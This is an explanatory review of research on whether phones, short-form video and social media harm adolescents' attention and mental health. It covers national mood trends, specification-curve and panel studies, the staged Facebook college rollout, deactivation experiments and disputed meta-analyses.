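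The researchers say that the phone block reduced depression symptoms more than antidepressants do. This comparison favors the phone block, because the comparison group in most antidepressant trials takes a placebo and may expect to get better. People in Castelo's waiting group knew they were waiting, while those with the block knew they were in a study of phones and wellbeing.

Expectations affect the attention test less than they affect questionnaires, and the trial offers some evidence of this. In the first two weeks, the waiting group reported fewer lapses of attention than before, although its phones still worked normally and its test scores had not improved. In the group with blocked phones, reported lapses fell much more than test performance rose. People's ratings of their own attention can evidently change when their measured attention does not, which is another reason to be careful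 with surveys that rely on such ratings.

Only 119 of the 467 participants, about a quarter, had the block active for at least 10 of the 14 days. The main analysis included people whether or not they complied, which probably makes the estimated effect smaller than that of a complete block, but it left out anyone who missed a round of measurement. About two thirds (313 people) completed all three rounds of questionnaires, and only 244 were in the main analysis of the attention test. Dropout was similar in the two groups, but those who left had started with worse mental health and attention, so the results may not apply to the people who most need help. They may also not apply to people who are happy with their phone use, because 83% of the participants were motivated to reduce theirs.

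### A passing effect or a lasting one

The trial is good evidence that constant mobile internet slightly reduces sustained attention in adults who want to use their phones less. It does not show how much of this effect comes from short videos, because the block also removed email, news, games and every other online app. The trial is also evidence against permanent damage, since these adults' attention improved after two weeks without mobile internet. Two weeks after the first group got mobile internet back, its average score was still 2.85, and its members were using their phones less than before the trial.

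Teenagers may respond differently from the adults in Castelo's trial, who mostly grew up before TikTok existed. Many of today's 14-year-olds have watched short videos since primary school. If attention is easier to alter while it is still developing, a trial with 32-year-olds would not detect this. The ABCD results are compatible with either a small lasting effect in adolescence or small temporary effects that parents see every evening because the phone is there every evening.

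Researchers could test whether short-form video weakens attention by randomly assigning some teenagers to go without it for several months while keeping their messages and other apps. They would need to test sustained attention and inhibitory control directly, ask teachers who did not know each pupil's group to rate everyday inattention, and repeat the tests some months after the videos returned. Until someone does this, there is better support for keeping phones away during homework and lessons, which is part of the reasoning behind school phone bans, than for the claim that short videos permanently damage a generation's attention.

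## What do surveys and long-term studies show about mental health?

Several governments have surveyed teenagers' moods for decades, so researchers have more data on mood than on attention. In the United States, teenagers' reported moods worsened sharply in the 2010s. The share of high school students reporting persistent sadness or hopelessness was about 28% in 2011, 37% in 2019 and 42% in 2021, based on increases that Education Week (2023) reported from a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) survey. Among girls, the share was 57% in 2021, a relative increase of nearly 60% in ten years and almost double the rate for boys, according to Healio's *CDC teen girls experiencing record level of sadness, hopelessness* (2023).

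Self-harm also rose among girls in Britain, where Morgan and colleagues (2017) found a 68% increase in general practice records among girls aged 13 to 16 between 2011 and 2014. The American suicide rate for people aged 10 to 24 rose from 6.8 per 100,000 in 2007 to 10.7 in 2018, so the increase began before most teenagers had smartphones. Most of those who died were male, although girls report more sadness.

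American figures have since improved. The share of 12- to 17-year-olds who had a major depressive episode in the past year fell from 20.8% in 2021 to 15.4% in 2024, according to the American Hospital Association (AHA), and was 15.1% in 2025, according to the federal health agency SAMHSA (2026). The share with serious thoughts of suicide fell from 12.9% in 2021 to 10.1% in 2024 and was 10.3% in 2025. In 2025, SAMHSA also asked for the first time about self-harm without suicidal intent, and 11.2% reported it.

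Yockey, Apu and colleagues (2026), in *Decreasing prevalence in youth depressive episodes*, interpret the fall in depressive episodes up to 2024 as a partial recovery from the pandemic. The CDC's *Youth Health in Focus* (2026) also reports less sadness among high school students in 2025 than in 2023, but more than in 2015. Voronoi, a data-graphics site, puts depressive episodes at 8.1% in 2009, but CBS News reported that SAMHSA has warned against comparing its newer results with those from before 2021 because its methods changed.

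The decline is regional. Helliwell, Layard and colleagues (2026), in *World Happiness Report 2026*, compared how people rated their lives in 2006–2010 and 2023–2025. Under-25s' ratings fell both in absolute terms and relative to older people's only in Western Europe and in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, taken as a group. In the other eight regions, home to about 90% of the world's population, young people's ratings rose or at least improved relative to adults', though young people there also use social media heavily.

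### The argument from timing

The psychologist Jean Twenge pointed out that teenage depression began to climb around 2012, just as the share of Americans who owned a smartphone passed half. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch have since developed this into a broader case. In *Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026), they argue separately that social media is not reasonably safe for adolescents and that its rapid adoption in the early 2010s contributed substantially to the rise in mental illness in many Western countries.

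On safety, they cite surveys of young people, surveys of adults who work with or raise them, company documents, one-time and long-term studies, trials and natural experiments. They then argue that such widespread harm, together with the timing, makes social media a likely cause of the trend. Separating the claim about safety from the claim about the trend is useful because an app could harm many children without explaining most of a national rise in depression.

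The timing is much weaker evidence that recommendation algorithms in particular are responsible. Facebook and YouTube were already ranking content by 2012, but Instagram began ranking its feed in 2016 and TikTok launched in the United States in 2018, both too late to have started the rise. Depression in the United States also fell after 2021, while short videos took up more of people's time on Instagram. Recovery from the pandemic could be hiding continuing harm from feeds, but there is no sign of that harm in the national trend.

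Several other changes might explain the rise:

- **Screening and diagnosis.** Doctors may be finding more of the distress that was always there. The economists Adriana Corredor-Waldron and Janet Currie attributed much of the rise in suicide-related hospital visits in New Jersey to new screening advice and a change in how hospitals recorded self-harm. Neither change would directly alter anonymous survey answers, though teenagers may have become readier to describe themselves as depressed. Deaths are harder still to explain this way.
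- **School.** Pressure from schoolwork could affect girls more, but it would have had to increase in several countries at about the same time. School clearly matters. Among girls in the United Kingdom and Ireland, Helliwell and colleagues report that moving from a weak to a strong sense of belonging at school went with a gain in life satisfaction four times as large as moving from high to low social media use.
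- **The economy.** The 2008 financial crisis hurt many families, but American unemployment fell through most of the 2010s while teenagers' moods worsened.
- **The pandemic.** It may explain much of the rise between 2019 and 2021, but about 9 of the 14 percentage points in the CDC figures came earlier.

None of these explanations accounts for the whole pattern, and social media does not easily explain why young people's wellbeing held up in some countries. Researchers can't identify the cause from national trends alone, because dozens of things changed in the same decade, so they compared individual teenagers.

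### Potatoes and 600 million analyses

Researchers can analyze the same large survey in many ways. They can measure wellbeing by life satisfaction, self-esteem or symptoms, count television as screen time or leave it out, and adjust for family income or not. Five measures of wellbeing, four of technology use and two sets of adjustments allow 40 different analyses, and a researcher who expects harm may settle on one that shows it.

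Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019), in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, used specification-curve analysis to deal with this. They listed every defensible combination of measures and adjustments in three American and British surveys covering 355,358 adolescents. One survey allowed more than 600 million combinations, so they ran a sample of about 20,000 of them. They sorted the estimates by size to form a curve and took the median. To see how much of the result could be due to chance, they repeated the procedure on simulated data with no real association.

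Technology use was associated with slightly lower wellbeing, but it explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing between adolescents. That corresponds to a correlation of about −0.06. With a correlation of that size, roughly 52 of the 100 heaviest users and 48 of the 100 lightest would fall in the lower half for wellbeing. Regularly eating potatoes had almost as negative an association with wellbeing, and wearing glasses had a more negative one.

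The comparison with potatoes shows that in a large enough survey almost everything correlates slightly with everything else, so a tiny association is poor evidence of harm. But it doesn't rule out harm, because a severe effect on a few people would also explain only a small share of the variation.

### Girls and social media

Twenge, Haidt and others replied that Orben and Przybylski had obscured the problem by pooling social media with television and games, and girls with boys. When Twenge, Haidt and colleagues applied the same method in 2022 to social media and girls separately, they found considerably stronger associations.

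Newer data from Manchester show how pooling can do this. Cheng, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025), in *How do social media use, gaming frequency, and internalizing symptoms predict each other*, analysed #BeeWell, a large school survey. Internalising symptoms are inward signs of distress such as worry and low mood. Their correlations with technology use in the first year were:

| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
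| Time on social media | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Gaming frequency | 0.05 | −0.07 |

For girls and social media, the shared variation is 5.7%. The plain average of the four correlations is 0.08, which implies only 0.6% shared variation, close to Orben and Przybylski's figure. The critics were right that a result for "screens" and "adolescents" is weak evidence about girls on Instagram.

An international survey of more than 270,000 pupils aged 15 and 16, described by Helliwell and colleagues, shows a similar difference. In Western Europe, girls who used social media for over seven hours a day rated their life satisfaction almost a full point lower, on a ten-point scale, than girls who used it for under an hour. The gap for boys there was almost half a point. In the other 35 countries, the gap was roughly half as large for girls and close to zero for boys. But the heaviest users, especially boys, were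 more likely than light users to be either very dissatisfied or completely satisfied, so the modest average gap reflects a mix of teenagers who are doing badly and others who are doing very well.

What girls do on social media seems to matter too. *Does gender matter?* (2022) found more symptoms among adolescents who chatted or presented themselves online more, and the link with self-presentation was stronger in girls. A different activity, online sociability, was linked to fewer symptoms, particularly in boys. All of these findings compare people at a single point in time, so reverse causation or a third factor, such as conflict at home, could explain them.

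### Comparing teenagers with themselves

Long-term studies can rule out some of these explanations by comparing each teenager with herself over time, as Orben and colleagues did. This separates changes within a person from lasting differences between people, such as one girl always being sadder and spending more time online than another.

The usual method has an unwieldy name, the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model. It splits each measurement into the average for everyone that year, the person's own stable difference from that average, and what remains. If u is what remains of a person's social media use in year *t* and d is what remains of her depressive symptoms, then

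d(t + 1) = a × d(t) + b × u(t) + error

u(t + 1) = c × u(t) + e × d(t) + error

Here *b* shows whether a year of unusually heavy use comes before a year of unusually many symptoms, and *e* shows the reverse. Researchers usually express both in standard deviations (SD).

Two large studies from 2025 applied this model and reached opposite headline conclusions. *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence*, by Nagata, Otmar and colleagues, used data from the ABCD Study of American children, while Cheng and colleagues used data from the Manchester pupils.

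| | ABCD (Nagata and colleagues) | #BeeWell (Cheng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 11,876 | 25,629 |
| Age | 9–10 at the start, followed for three years | About 12½ at the start, followed for two years |
| Period | 2016 to 2022 | 2021 to 2023 |
| Who rated symptoms | Parent or other caregiver | The pupils |
| Heavier use, then more symptoms (*b*) | 0.03, then 0.07 and 0.09 | −0.01 for girls; −0.03, then 0.00 for boys |
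| More symptoms, then heavier use (*e*) | 0.00 | 0.01 for girls; 0.02 to 0.03 for boys |
| Link between people's usual levels | −0.01 | 0.27 for girls; 0.12 for boys |

In the ABCD data, the second and third values of *b* differed clearly from zero, but the first did not. In the Manchester data, no value of *b* or *e* did. American children who generally used social media more were no more depressed than others, but a rise in a child's own use was followed by more depressive symptoms. Among Manchester girls, by contrast, heavier users were generally more distressed, but a rise in a girl's own use did not predict more distress a year later.

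The American result is smaller than its publicity suggested. UCSF's *Yes, Social Media Might Be Making Kids Depressed* (2025) reported that average use rose from 7 to 73 minutes a day over the study while depressive symptoms rose 35%. That 35% was an increase of 0.42 points in the average symptom score, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. Use and symptoms both tend to increase as children approach their teens, so the fact that they rose together does not show that one caused the other. The coefficient of 0.09 implies that a child whose use was one standard deviation above her usual level would score at most about 0.2 points higher the following year.

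The Manchester result does not rule out a very small effect. By a rough conversion of its margin of error, the coefficient for girls could be as high as 0.03 or 0.04. The lower end of the American estimates is close to that, so an effect of this size is nearly compatible with both studies.

The two teams disagree partly about how large an effect must be to matter. Both cited the same benchmarks, under which 0.07 is a medium effect for such models. But Cheng and colleagues also considered effects below 0.10 probably not meaningful, because unrelated variables often correlate that much in large samples. They could have dismissed Nagata's results on that basis.

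The children also differed in how much social media they already used. Most of the Americans used almost none at the start, so a rise in use often meant getting a first account or phone, while many Manchester pupils were already regular users. Starting social media at 11 may have a larger effect than adding an hour of use at 13. That would fit the earlier finding by Orben and colleagues of a sensitive period for girls aged 11 to 13, though the Manchester girls were only just leaving that age range.

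Who rated the symptoms may matter even more, since the ABCD link between problematic use and ADHD symptoms disappeared when teenagers rated their own symptoms. Parents can also miss sadness that a child hides. But the Manchester pupils reported both their use and their feelings, and a pupil in a low mood may answer every question more negatively, which would inflate correlations within the same survey.

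Annual surveys can also miss effects that fade within weeks. In the first two Manchester surveys, girls had more symptoms than usual when they were using social media more than usual. The feed might have upset them within days, or a bad school term might have increased both their use and their symptoms.

Other long-term studies are equally mixed. Nagata and colleagues cite an Australian study from 2013 to 2015 that found no link in either direction, and a Dutch one from 2016 to 2018 in which problematic use, but not the amount of use, preceded poorer mental health. *Bidirectional Longitudinal Associations Between Problematic Social Media Use and Emotional Symptoms in Adolescents* (Remondi, La Tona and colleagues, 2026) reports that problematic use and emotional symptoms predict each other. In *Affective reactivity to upward social comparisons* (2026), early adolescents' emotional reactions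 to people who seemed better off predicted rising depressive symptoms, but their social media use did not. Together with Tang and colleagues' results on compulsive viewing, these findings suggest that losing control of use, or feeling worse after comparing oneself with others, is a better warning sign than hours of use.

### What the experts conclude

In a 2024 *Nature* review of Haidt's *The Anxious Generation*, the psychologist Candice Odgers argued that researchers had looked for large effects and found mostly small or inconsistent associations. She thinks distressed teenagers may use social media differently, and that blaming the apps could distract from causes such as violence, discrimination and economic hardship. Orben and Przybylski also consider the evidence too weak for confident claims about a whole generation. All three could be right even if some feeds harm some children.

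The rise from 36% to 57% in the share of girls reporting sadness in the American survey corresponds to a shift of roughly 0.53 SD in the whole distribution. If average social media use rose by 1 SD and the entire Manchester correlation of 0.24 were causal, that would account for less than half of the shift. With the same rise in use, an effect of 0.08, between Nagata's two later estimates, would account for about 15%, or more if it built up over several years.

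Haidt and his colleagues reasonably object that this sort of calculation compares heavy and light users within a generation that has moved online together. A girl without Instagram may still be lonely because her friends are at home on it. Helliwell and colleagues describe European data that fit this idea. Internet use was associated with higher wellbeing where few of a person's peers used social media, and with lower wellbeing where many did. Comparisons between individuals could therefore underestimate the total harm, but they can't show by how much.

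Official reports have applied different burdens of proof to social media. In May 2023, the US Surgeon General advised that there was not enough evidence to call it sufficiently safe for children. Later that year, a committee of the US National Academies concluded that research did not support the claim that social media causes changes in adolescent health across the population. These statements can both be true, and which one a regulator sides with will depend on whether it requires proof of harm or, as with toys and medicines, proof of safety.

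A 2025 consensus statement led by the behavioural scientist Valerio Capraro, based on ratings by more than 100 researchers, found wide agreement that adolescent mental health had declined in several Western countries and that heavy use is associated with problems such as poor sleep. The researchers considered the evidence on causes and remedies weaker. It would be a mistake, however, to treat each such report as a separate piece of evidence. For the *World Happiness Report*, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski compared three prominent expert reports and found that they shared fewer than 1% of their sources, although they relied on similar kinds of research. The reports also differed in how accurately they cited studies and how openly they acknowledged limitations.

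The *World Happiness Report* includes both sides of this disagreement. Haidt and Rausch argue that social media contributed substantially to the historical decline. The chapter on international evidence concludes that differences in the link between use and wellbeing do not account for the large drops in English-speaking countries and Western Europe. The editors call heavy use "an important part of the explanation" in those regions, but not a full one. The surveys support the editors' warning about heavy users better than they support any estimate of how much social media contributed to the decline.

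### Why hours reveal little about the feed

Almost all of this research relies on teenagers' estimates of their own usage time. Cheng and colleagues asked a single question about a normal weekday, with seven hours or more as the top answer. Random errors in these estimates will make a real association look weaker, but if unhappy teenagers overestimate their use, the association will look stronger.

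Even an accurate measure of time spent on an app does not show which videos the algorithm recommended. In the study by Griffiths and colleagues, people with eating disorders spent about as long on TikTok as other users but received very different videos, so a survey of hours alone would have shown little difference between the groups.

The Manchester pupils divided their time between active uses, such as chatting and posting, and passive ones, such as browsing feeds. Neither kind of use predicted more symptoms a year later, and boys who browsed more than usual in the first year had slightly fewer symptoms in the second. But "browsing feeds" includes looking at a friend's holiday photos, football clips and videos about self-harm, whether or not an algorithm selected them.

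Comparing platforms gives slightly more direct evidence about recommender systems. In Latin American data described by Helliwell and colleagues, people who used platforms built mainly for social connection were happier, while heavy users of platforms driven by algorithmic selection tended to be less happy. We would expect this pattern if ranked feeds were harmful, but also if lonely people, with fewer friends to message, spent more time watching videos.

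## What do experiments and natural experiments show about cause?

Surveys can mislead researchers about cause. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) measured the size of this problem in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*. In 2020 they paid thousands of Americans to leave Facebook or Instagram and randomly chose who would stay away longest. They then ignored the random assignment and estimated the effect from the same data in two conventional ways, by comparing heavier users with lighter ones and by following individuals over time. Both methods gave biased estimates, which were sometimes too high, sometimes too low, and sometimes had the wrong sign.

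Experiments and natural experiments avoid much of this bias, but they measure different effects. A deactivation experiment estimates how leaving an app affects someone while nearly everyone she knows stays. A natural experiment based on a staggered launch can show how an app's arrival affects a whole community, including people who never join. Both designs remove or add the entire app, so neither isolates the effect of the recommender system.

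### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and to the general public in September 2006. In between, it admitted American colleges a few at a time, and students needed an email address from an admitted college to join. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) matched Facebook's launch dates at 775 colleges to a national student health survey with more than 430,000 responses from 2000 to 2008. By September 2005, about 85% of students at colleges with access had a profile.

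The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing changes in students' mental health at colleges that got Facebook with changes over the same period at colleges without it. Comparing students only before and after the launch would have mixed Facebook's effect with everything else that changed in those years. Comparing colleges with and without Facebook at a single point in time would have been misleading, because the first colleges to get it were more selective and their students already reported worse mental health.

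Suppose that average distress at one college rises from 0.10 to 0.25 SD after Facebook arrives, while at a college still waiting for access it rises from 0.00 to 0.06. The changes are 0.15 and 0.06, so the estimated effect is 0.09 SD. The lasting gap between the colleges drops out of the calculation. So does anything that affects both equally, such as a weak job market. For many colleges at once, the researchers used an equation of this form:

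distress = college + survey date + β × Facebook + student's characteristics + error

"Facebook" is 1 if the college had access when the student answered and 0 otherwise, and β is the effect of Facebook's arrival.

The method would still fail if something else had upset students at each college just as Facebook arrived. Braghieri and colleagues found no sign that distress was already rising faster at colleges about to get access. They also compared students at the same college, in the same survey, who had enrolled in different years and so had had access for different lengths of time. Students with longer access tended to have worse mental health. This comparison does not depend on different colleges following similar trends.

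On average, Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations (confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.15). The researchers equate this to a rise in the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%, or to about 22% of the effect of losing a job on mental health. Symptoms of depression and anxiety increased most, while anorexia and bulimia hardly changed. The effect was larger among students whose age, sex and other fixed characteristics put them at higher risk of mental illness. These students also became more likely to receive a diagnosis or take antidepressants.

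The researchers favor social comparison as the explanation. Students who lived off campus, came from poorer families or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority were more affected, perhaps because they saw parties they had missed. Facebook also changed students' beliefs about how much their peers drank. The researchers found no significant evidence that the site harmed students by disrupting their work or sleep.

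A modern feed can't have caused any of this. As *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out, the early site had profiles and friend lists but no content feed, general photo sharing or short-form video. The study is therefore good evidence that a social network can worsen young adults' mental health, but it provides no evidence that a recommendation algorithm does. It suggests that some harm from social comparison would remain if platforms switched their algorithms off.

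Braghieri and colleagues also calculate that Facebook could account for about 24% of the rise in severe depression among college students between 2000 and 2019. They divide their estimated effect of 2.96 percentage points by the total rise of about 12.15 percentage points. This assumes that Facebook affected students in 2019 as it did in 2005, and that its effect does not build up over time, although their results suggest it does. The 24% figure is therefore better read as an illustration than an estimate.

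Researchers have used the spread of high-speed internet in a similar way. Donati and others (2022), cited by Braghieri and colleagues, found that access to it increased mental disorders among young adults in Italy. But broadband also brings games, films and online gambling, so this finding is harder to attribute to social media than the college study's result.

### Paying people to leave

In a deactivation experiment, researchers control who leaves a platform. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2019), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues had some American adults leave Facebook for four weeks. Among roughly 1,600 participants, leaving improved wellbeing by about 0.09 standard deviations, with a wide margin of error. The trial was too small to compare age groups reliably.

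The 2020 experiment was about 20 times larger, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who used the relevant app for at least 15 minutes a day. The researchers offered 27% of them $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the presidential election. The others received $25 to deactivate for only the first week. In surveys before and after, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

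Leaving Facebook improved these feelings by 0.060 SD on average, and leaving Instagram improved them by 0.041 SD. The Facebook result is unlikely to be due to chance. The Instagram result was statistically significant on its own, but not after Allcott and colleagues corrected for the many outcomes they tested. An average gain of 0.038 points on the five-point answer scale is equivalent to 3.8% of people moving from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often".

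The age groups that gained most differed between the platforms. On Instagram, women aged 18 to 24 gained 0.111 SD from leaving, while the estimates for older women and for men were less than half as large and could have been due to chance. On Facebook, people aged 35 and over gained more than younger people. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, and the evidence that Instagram's effect differs between the groups is only suggestive. But many people already suspected that Instagram was worst for young women, which makes the result more credible than a similar result for men over 50 would be.

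Tracking software on some participants' phones showed that leaving Instagram freed 20 minutes a day, all of which went to other apps, including TikTok and YouTube. Leaving Facebook cut total app use by only 9 minutes a day. The Instagram result therefore reflects the effect of replacing Instagram with a mix of competing apps, and leaving all feeds at once could have a larger effect. Because the average user gained no time for sleep or friends, the result also suggests that the gain among young women came from avoiding something on Instagram.

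The experiment has other limits as evidence about teenagers. No participants were under 18, the weeks before an election are unusually stressful, and fewer than 1% of the people invited completed the study. Meta employees were among the researchers, though the independent academics were unpaid and had the final say over the analysis and text. Still, the large sample makes the estimates far more precise than those of earlier experiments, whose results ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 SD.

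### How the same trials gave two answers

In early 2024 the psychologist Christopher Ferguson combined 27 experiments and found that using less social media improved wellbeing by an average of 0.088 standard deviations. The margin of error included zero, so he concluded that experiments did not support the claim that cutting down would improve teenagers' mental health.

Zach Rausch and Jonathan Haidt replied to Ferguson in After Babel's *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments* (2024). They argued that he had mixed experiments in which people gave up social media for weeks with others in which they gave it up for a day or looked at Facebook in a laboratory for ten minutes. Rausch and Haidt kept Ferguson's effect sizes but separated the experiments by type and length. The statistician Matthew Jané then redid their calculation with a single model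 in *A Statistical Interrogation of “The Case for Causality, Part 1”* (2024). Positive numbers in the table mean that less social media was better, and brackets show the margin of error.

| Type of experiment | Rausch and Haidt (SD) | Jané (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting down for two weeks or more | 0.16 (0.06 to 0.26) | 0.18 (−0.005 to 0.36) |
| One week | 0.08 (−0.21 to 0.37) | 0.15 (−0.10 to 0.41) |
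| Less than one week | −0.17 (−0.28 to −0.05) | −0.17 (−0.44 to 0.10) |
| Brief exposure in a laboratory | 0.12 (−0.09 to 0.34) | 0.08 (−0.15 to 0.32) |

Rausch and Haidt think people felt worse in the shortest trials because of withdrawal, which may make heavy users anxious and irritable for up to two weeks after they stop. If so, averaging short trials with long ones hides a benefit of longer breaks. But people who give up an app for a day may feel worse because they are bored or miss a message, and neither is a symptom of addiction. The trials cannot show which explanation is right.

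Jané objected that Rausch and Haidt had chosen their groups after the results were known. Such choices affect the averages in the table. The one-week averages differ partly because one small experiment, whose participants were not asked to cut down, counts as a one-week trial in the first column and as a laboratory study in the second. Jané's margins of error are also wider, probably because the model assumes that true effects vary as much within each group as across the whole collection.

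When Jané analysed trials by their length in weeks instead of grouping them, longer trials were no more beneficial than shorter ones. However, this result depends on a few trials. One ten-week trial found a slight harm from cutting down, which pulls the fitted line downwards. Jané's code also enters two trials with fairly large benefits as one week long, although it places both in the group of longer trials. Thrul, Devkota and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*, allowed for a curve instead of a straight line and found that benefits peaked at around three weeks and then fell. A straight line fitted to such a curve can be flat. But only the ten-week trial in Jané's list lasted more than four weeks, so there is little evidence that benefits fade.

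Another problem is that Ferguson combines anxiety and depression with loneliness, self-esteem and life satisfaction. A later part of the After Babel series also alleges errors in Ferguson's effect sizes, sample sizes and choice of studies. Jané accepts that the average is close to zero but calculates that true effects in different experiments could range from −0.41 to 0.59 SD. With that much variation, an average near zero is poor evidence that cutting down never helps. Ferguson's data fit a modest benefit after a few weeks better than no effect, but they do not establish how large the benefit is.

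### What later reviews found

Three newer reviews, which combine more trials or focus on particular outcomes, all found that cutting down on social media helped: *The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025), *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (2025) and *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*.

| Review | Included | Participants | Average benefit (SD) |
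|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 32 articles | 5,544, average age 23 | Wellbeing 0.17 |
| *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* | 10 trials | 1,491, average age 24 | Depression 0.25 |
| *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* | 35 studies | 7,160, mostly of college age | Depression 0.22, anxiety 0.19 |

The reviews probably share many trials, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Longer trials had larger effects on depression in *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, but length made no consistent difference in the other two reviews. In *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms*, using social media less helped about twice as much as giving it up completely, though the difference could be due to chance. People might do better with moderate limits because they can still talk to friends.

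All three reviews have fewer participants in total than the 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiment, so none can have included its full results. The reviews' average effects are three to five times the experiment's estimates. Part of the reason may be that small trials with striking results are easier to publish, but the review of depression trials found little sign of this. Correcting for it reduced the average only from 0.28 to 0.25. It could matter more that many of the smaller trials restricted several apps, which makes it harder to switch to another feed, and that some recruited people who were already struggling. In one trial of 220 distressed college students, described by After Babel, those who limited social media to an hour a day for three weeks became less depressed and anxious and slept more.

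Expectations may also inflate the smaller trials' results, as in the trial that blocked mobile internet, because participants know what they have given up. In the 2020 experiment, everyone deactivated for at least a week, so everyone could believe they were in a deactivation study. That should reduce the difference in expectations between the groups, but not remove it. The larger payment might also have cheered people up. One advantage of the college study is that students who joined Facebook in 2004 weren't paid and had little reason to expect it to harm them.

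### One person leaving, or everyone

Even a perfect deactivation trial would show only what happens when individuals leave social media, not what life would be like without it. In an invented example, a girl scores 70 on a wellbeing scale with a standard deviation of 15 while she and all her friends use an app. If she alone leaves, she sleeps better but misses her friends' plans, and her score rises to 70.75. If everyone leaves, her friends make their plans at school and have more time in the evenings, and her score rises to 73.

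Suppose a trial takes one girl off an app while her friends stay on it. She sleeps more, but she also misses out on what her friends are doing there, so the trial might find a benefit of 0.05 SD when removing the app for everyone would bring a benefit of 0.2 SD. If missing out troubled her more than the extra sleep helped, the app would even appear to be good for her in the trial. The students who would have paid for their whole campus to leave TikTok described a similar situation.

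*Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (Felton, 2026) describes other ways an app can affect people who do not use it. Friends may show them its content, low moods can spread between people, and schools and clubs may come to assume that everyone is online. Felton also distinguishes joining an app from quitting it. A girl who has learned over two years to compare herself with influencers may keep doing it for weeks after she deletes Instagram, so quitting would undo only part of the harm of joining. Three years without social media might help her more than three weeks, though the relief of quitting could also wear off.

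For these reasons, Felton argues that small effects in short trials are little evidence against the idea that mass adoption harmed teenagers' mental health. The argument is sound, but it adds no evidence that mass adoption was very harmful. It mainly means that the trials leave the question open.

The college study helps here because Facebook reached whole campuses and the survey covered students with and without accounts. Facebook's effect on severe depression was 0.07 SD. The earlier deactivation experiment, in which people left Facebook individually, found a similar effect of 0.09 SD on a related question. Braghieri and colleagues note that this similarity would fit a harm that comes mostly from a person's own use, but they warn against reading much into the comparison because the studies took place more than a decade apart. Facebook had also been around for only a few semesters at the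 time of the college study, too short for a campus to reorganise its social life around it.

### Trials with teenagers

Most of the people in these trials are in their twenties or older. EducationHQ's *We don't know how the social media ban will impact our kids*, written by someone who helped review the experiments on restricting social media, reports that none had included anyone under 16. The ages reported in the newer reviews are consistent with this. A 13-year-old might react more strongly than a 23-year-old, both to the app and to being left out of it. Candice Odgers and colleagues have also argued that bans for teenagers lack evidence. José César Perales, an experimental psychologist who commented on their article in Science Media Centre Spain's *A study claims that social media bans for teenagers lack evidence*, noted that it was not a systematic review and drew on two earlier meta-analyses.

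The British government has tried restrictions on younger people. For Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026), researchers interviewed about 300 volunteer families before and after their 13- to 17-year-olds spent a month under one of three restrictions, such as a limit of 15 minutes a day. The study had no comparison group or objective measures of sleep. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to new policies announced on social media curfews*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward described it as a feasibility study. The interviews can show whether families manage to follow such rules, but not whether the rules improve teenagers' mental health.

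A trial in Bradford, England, led by Amy Orben, should provide much better evidence. It involves 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15, some of whom will use an app that caps their daily time on social media for six weeks (Bradford Research, *Bradford will be the site of the world's first major trial*). The trial tests time limits and curfews rather than a complete ban (University of Cambridge, *Thousands of UK schoolchildren to take part in major study*). The researchers planned to start in September 2026 and to have results by spring or summer 2027 (Lightfoot and Lewer, 2026, *Adolescent perspectives on potential social media restrictions for under 16s*).

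The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *The In Real Life (IRL) Trial*, lists anxiety as the main outcome and describes the trial as cluster-randomised, meaning that researchers assign whole groups of pupils together. A pupil whose classmates have the same limits misses out on less. This makes the trial more like a law or a school policy, though the pupil's friends elsewhere will still be online.

Even 4,000 pupils may not be enough to detect a very small effect. With 2,000 in each arm, a simple trial can reliably detect an effect as small as about 0.09 SD. Assigning pupils in groups usually makes a trial less sensitive, because pupils in the same school resemble one another, although measuring their anxiety beforehand can recover some of the lost sensitivity. If the Bradford trial finds no clear effect, there could still be an effect of 0.05 SD.

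### What a small average can hide

Effects in the largest deactivation experiment were about 0.05 SD. If removing an app improved every American teenager's symptom score by that much, the share who had a major depressive episode would fall from 15.1%, by the 2025 figures, to about 14.0%. This assumes that symptoms follow a bell curve and that the teenagers who had an episode are those above a cut-off. The drop is 11 in every thousand, or roughly 285,000 among 25 million teenagers.

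WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report* recounts a similar argument by the Happier Lives Institute, a research group, that an effect of 0.09 SD could do substantial harm across the millions of young people who use social media. *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* estimates that a short-term worldwide reduction in social media use could prevent 17.5% of cases of depressive symptoms. This estimate depends on results from a few weeks with mostly college-aged volunteers holding for everyone. With an effect of 0.05 SD, the same bell curve implies that between 7% and 8% of cases could be prevented.

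The effect also probably differs between teenagers. The average gain of 0.05 SD could come entirely from a gain of 0.5 SD for one teenager in ten. If those teenagers are already vulnerable, with 40% of them depressed, the same arithmetic lowers that share to about 23%. The number of depressed teenagers then falls by 17 in every thousand teenagers overall, instead of the 11 expected if everyone gained 0.05 SD.

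The uneven benefit would make scores in the group without the app only about 1% more spread out, which is far too little for most studies to detect. The average could also combine gains and losses. If a third of teenagers gained 0.3 SD, a third lost 0.15 SD because they missed their friends, and the rest did not change, the average gain would still be 0.05 SD.

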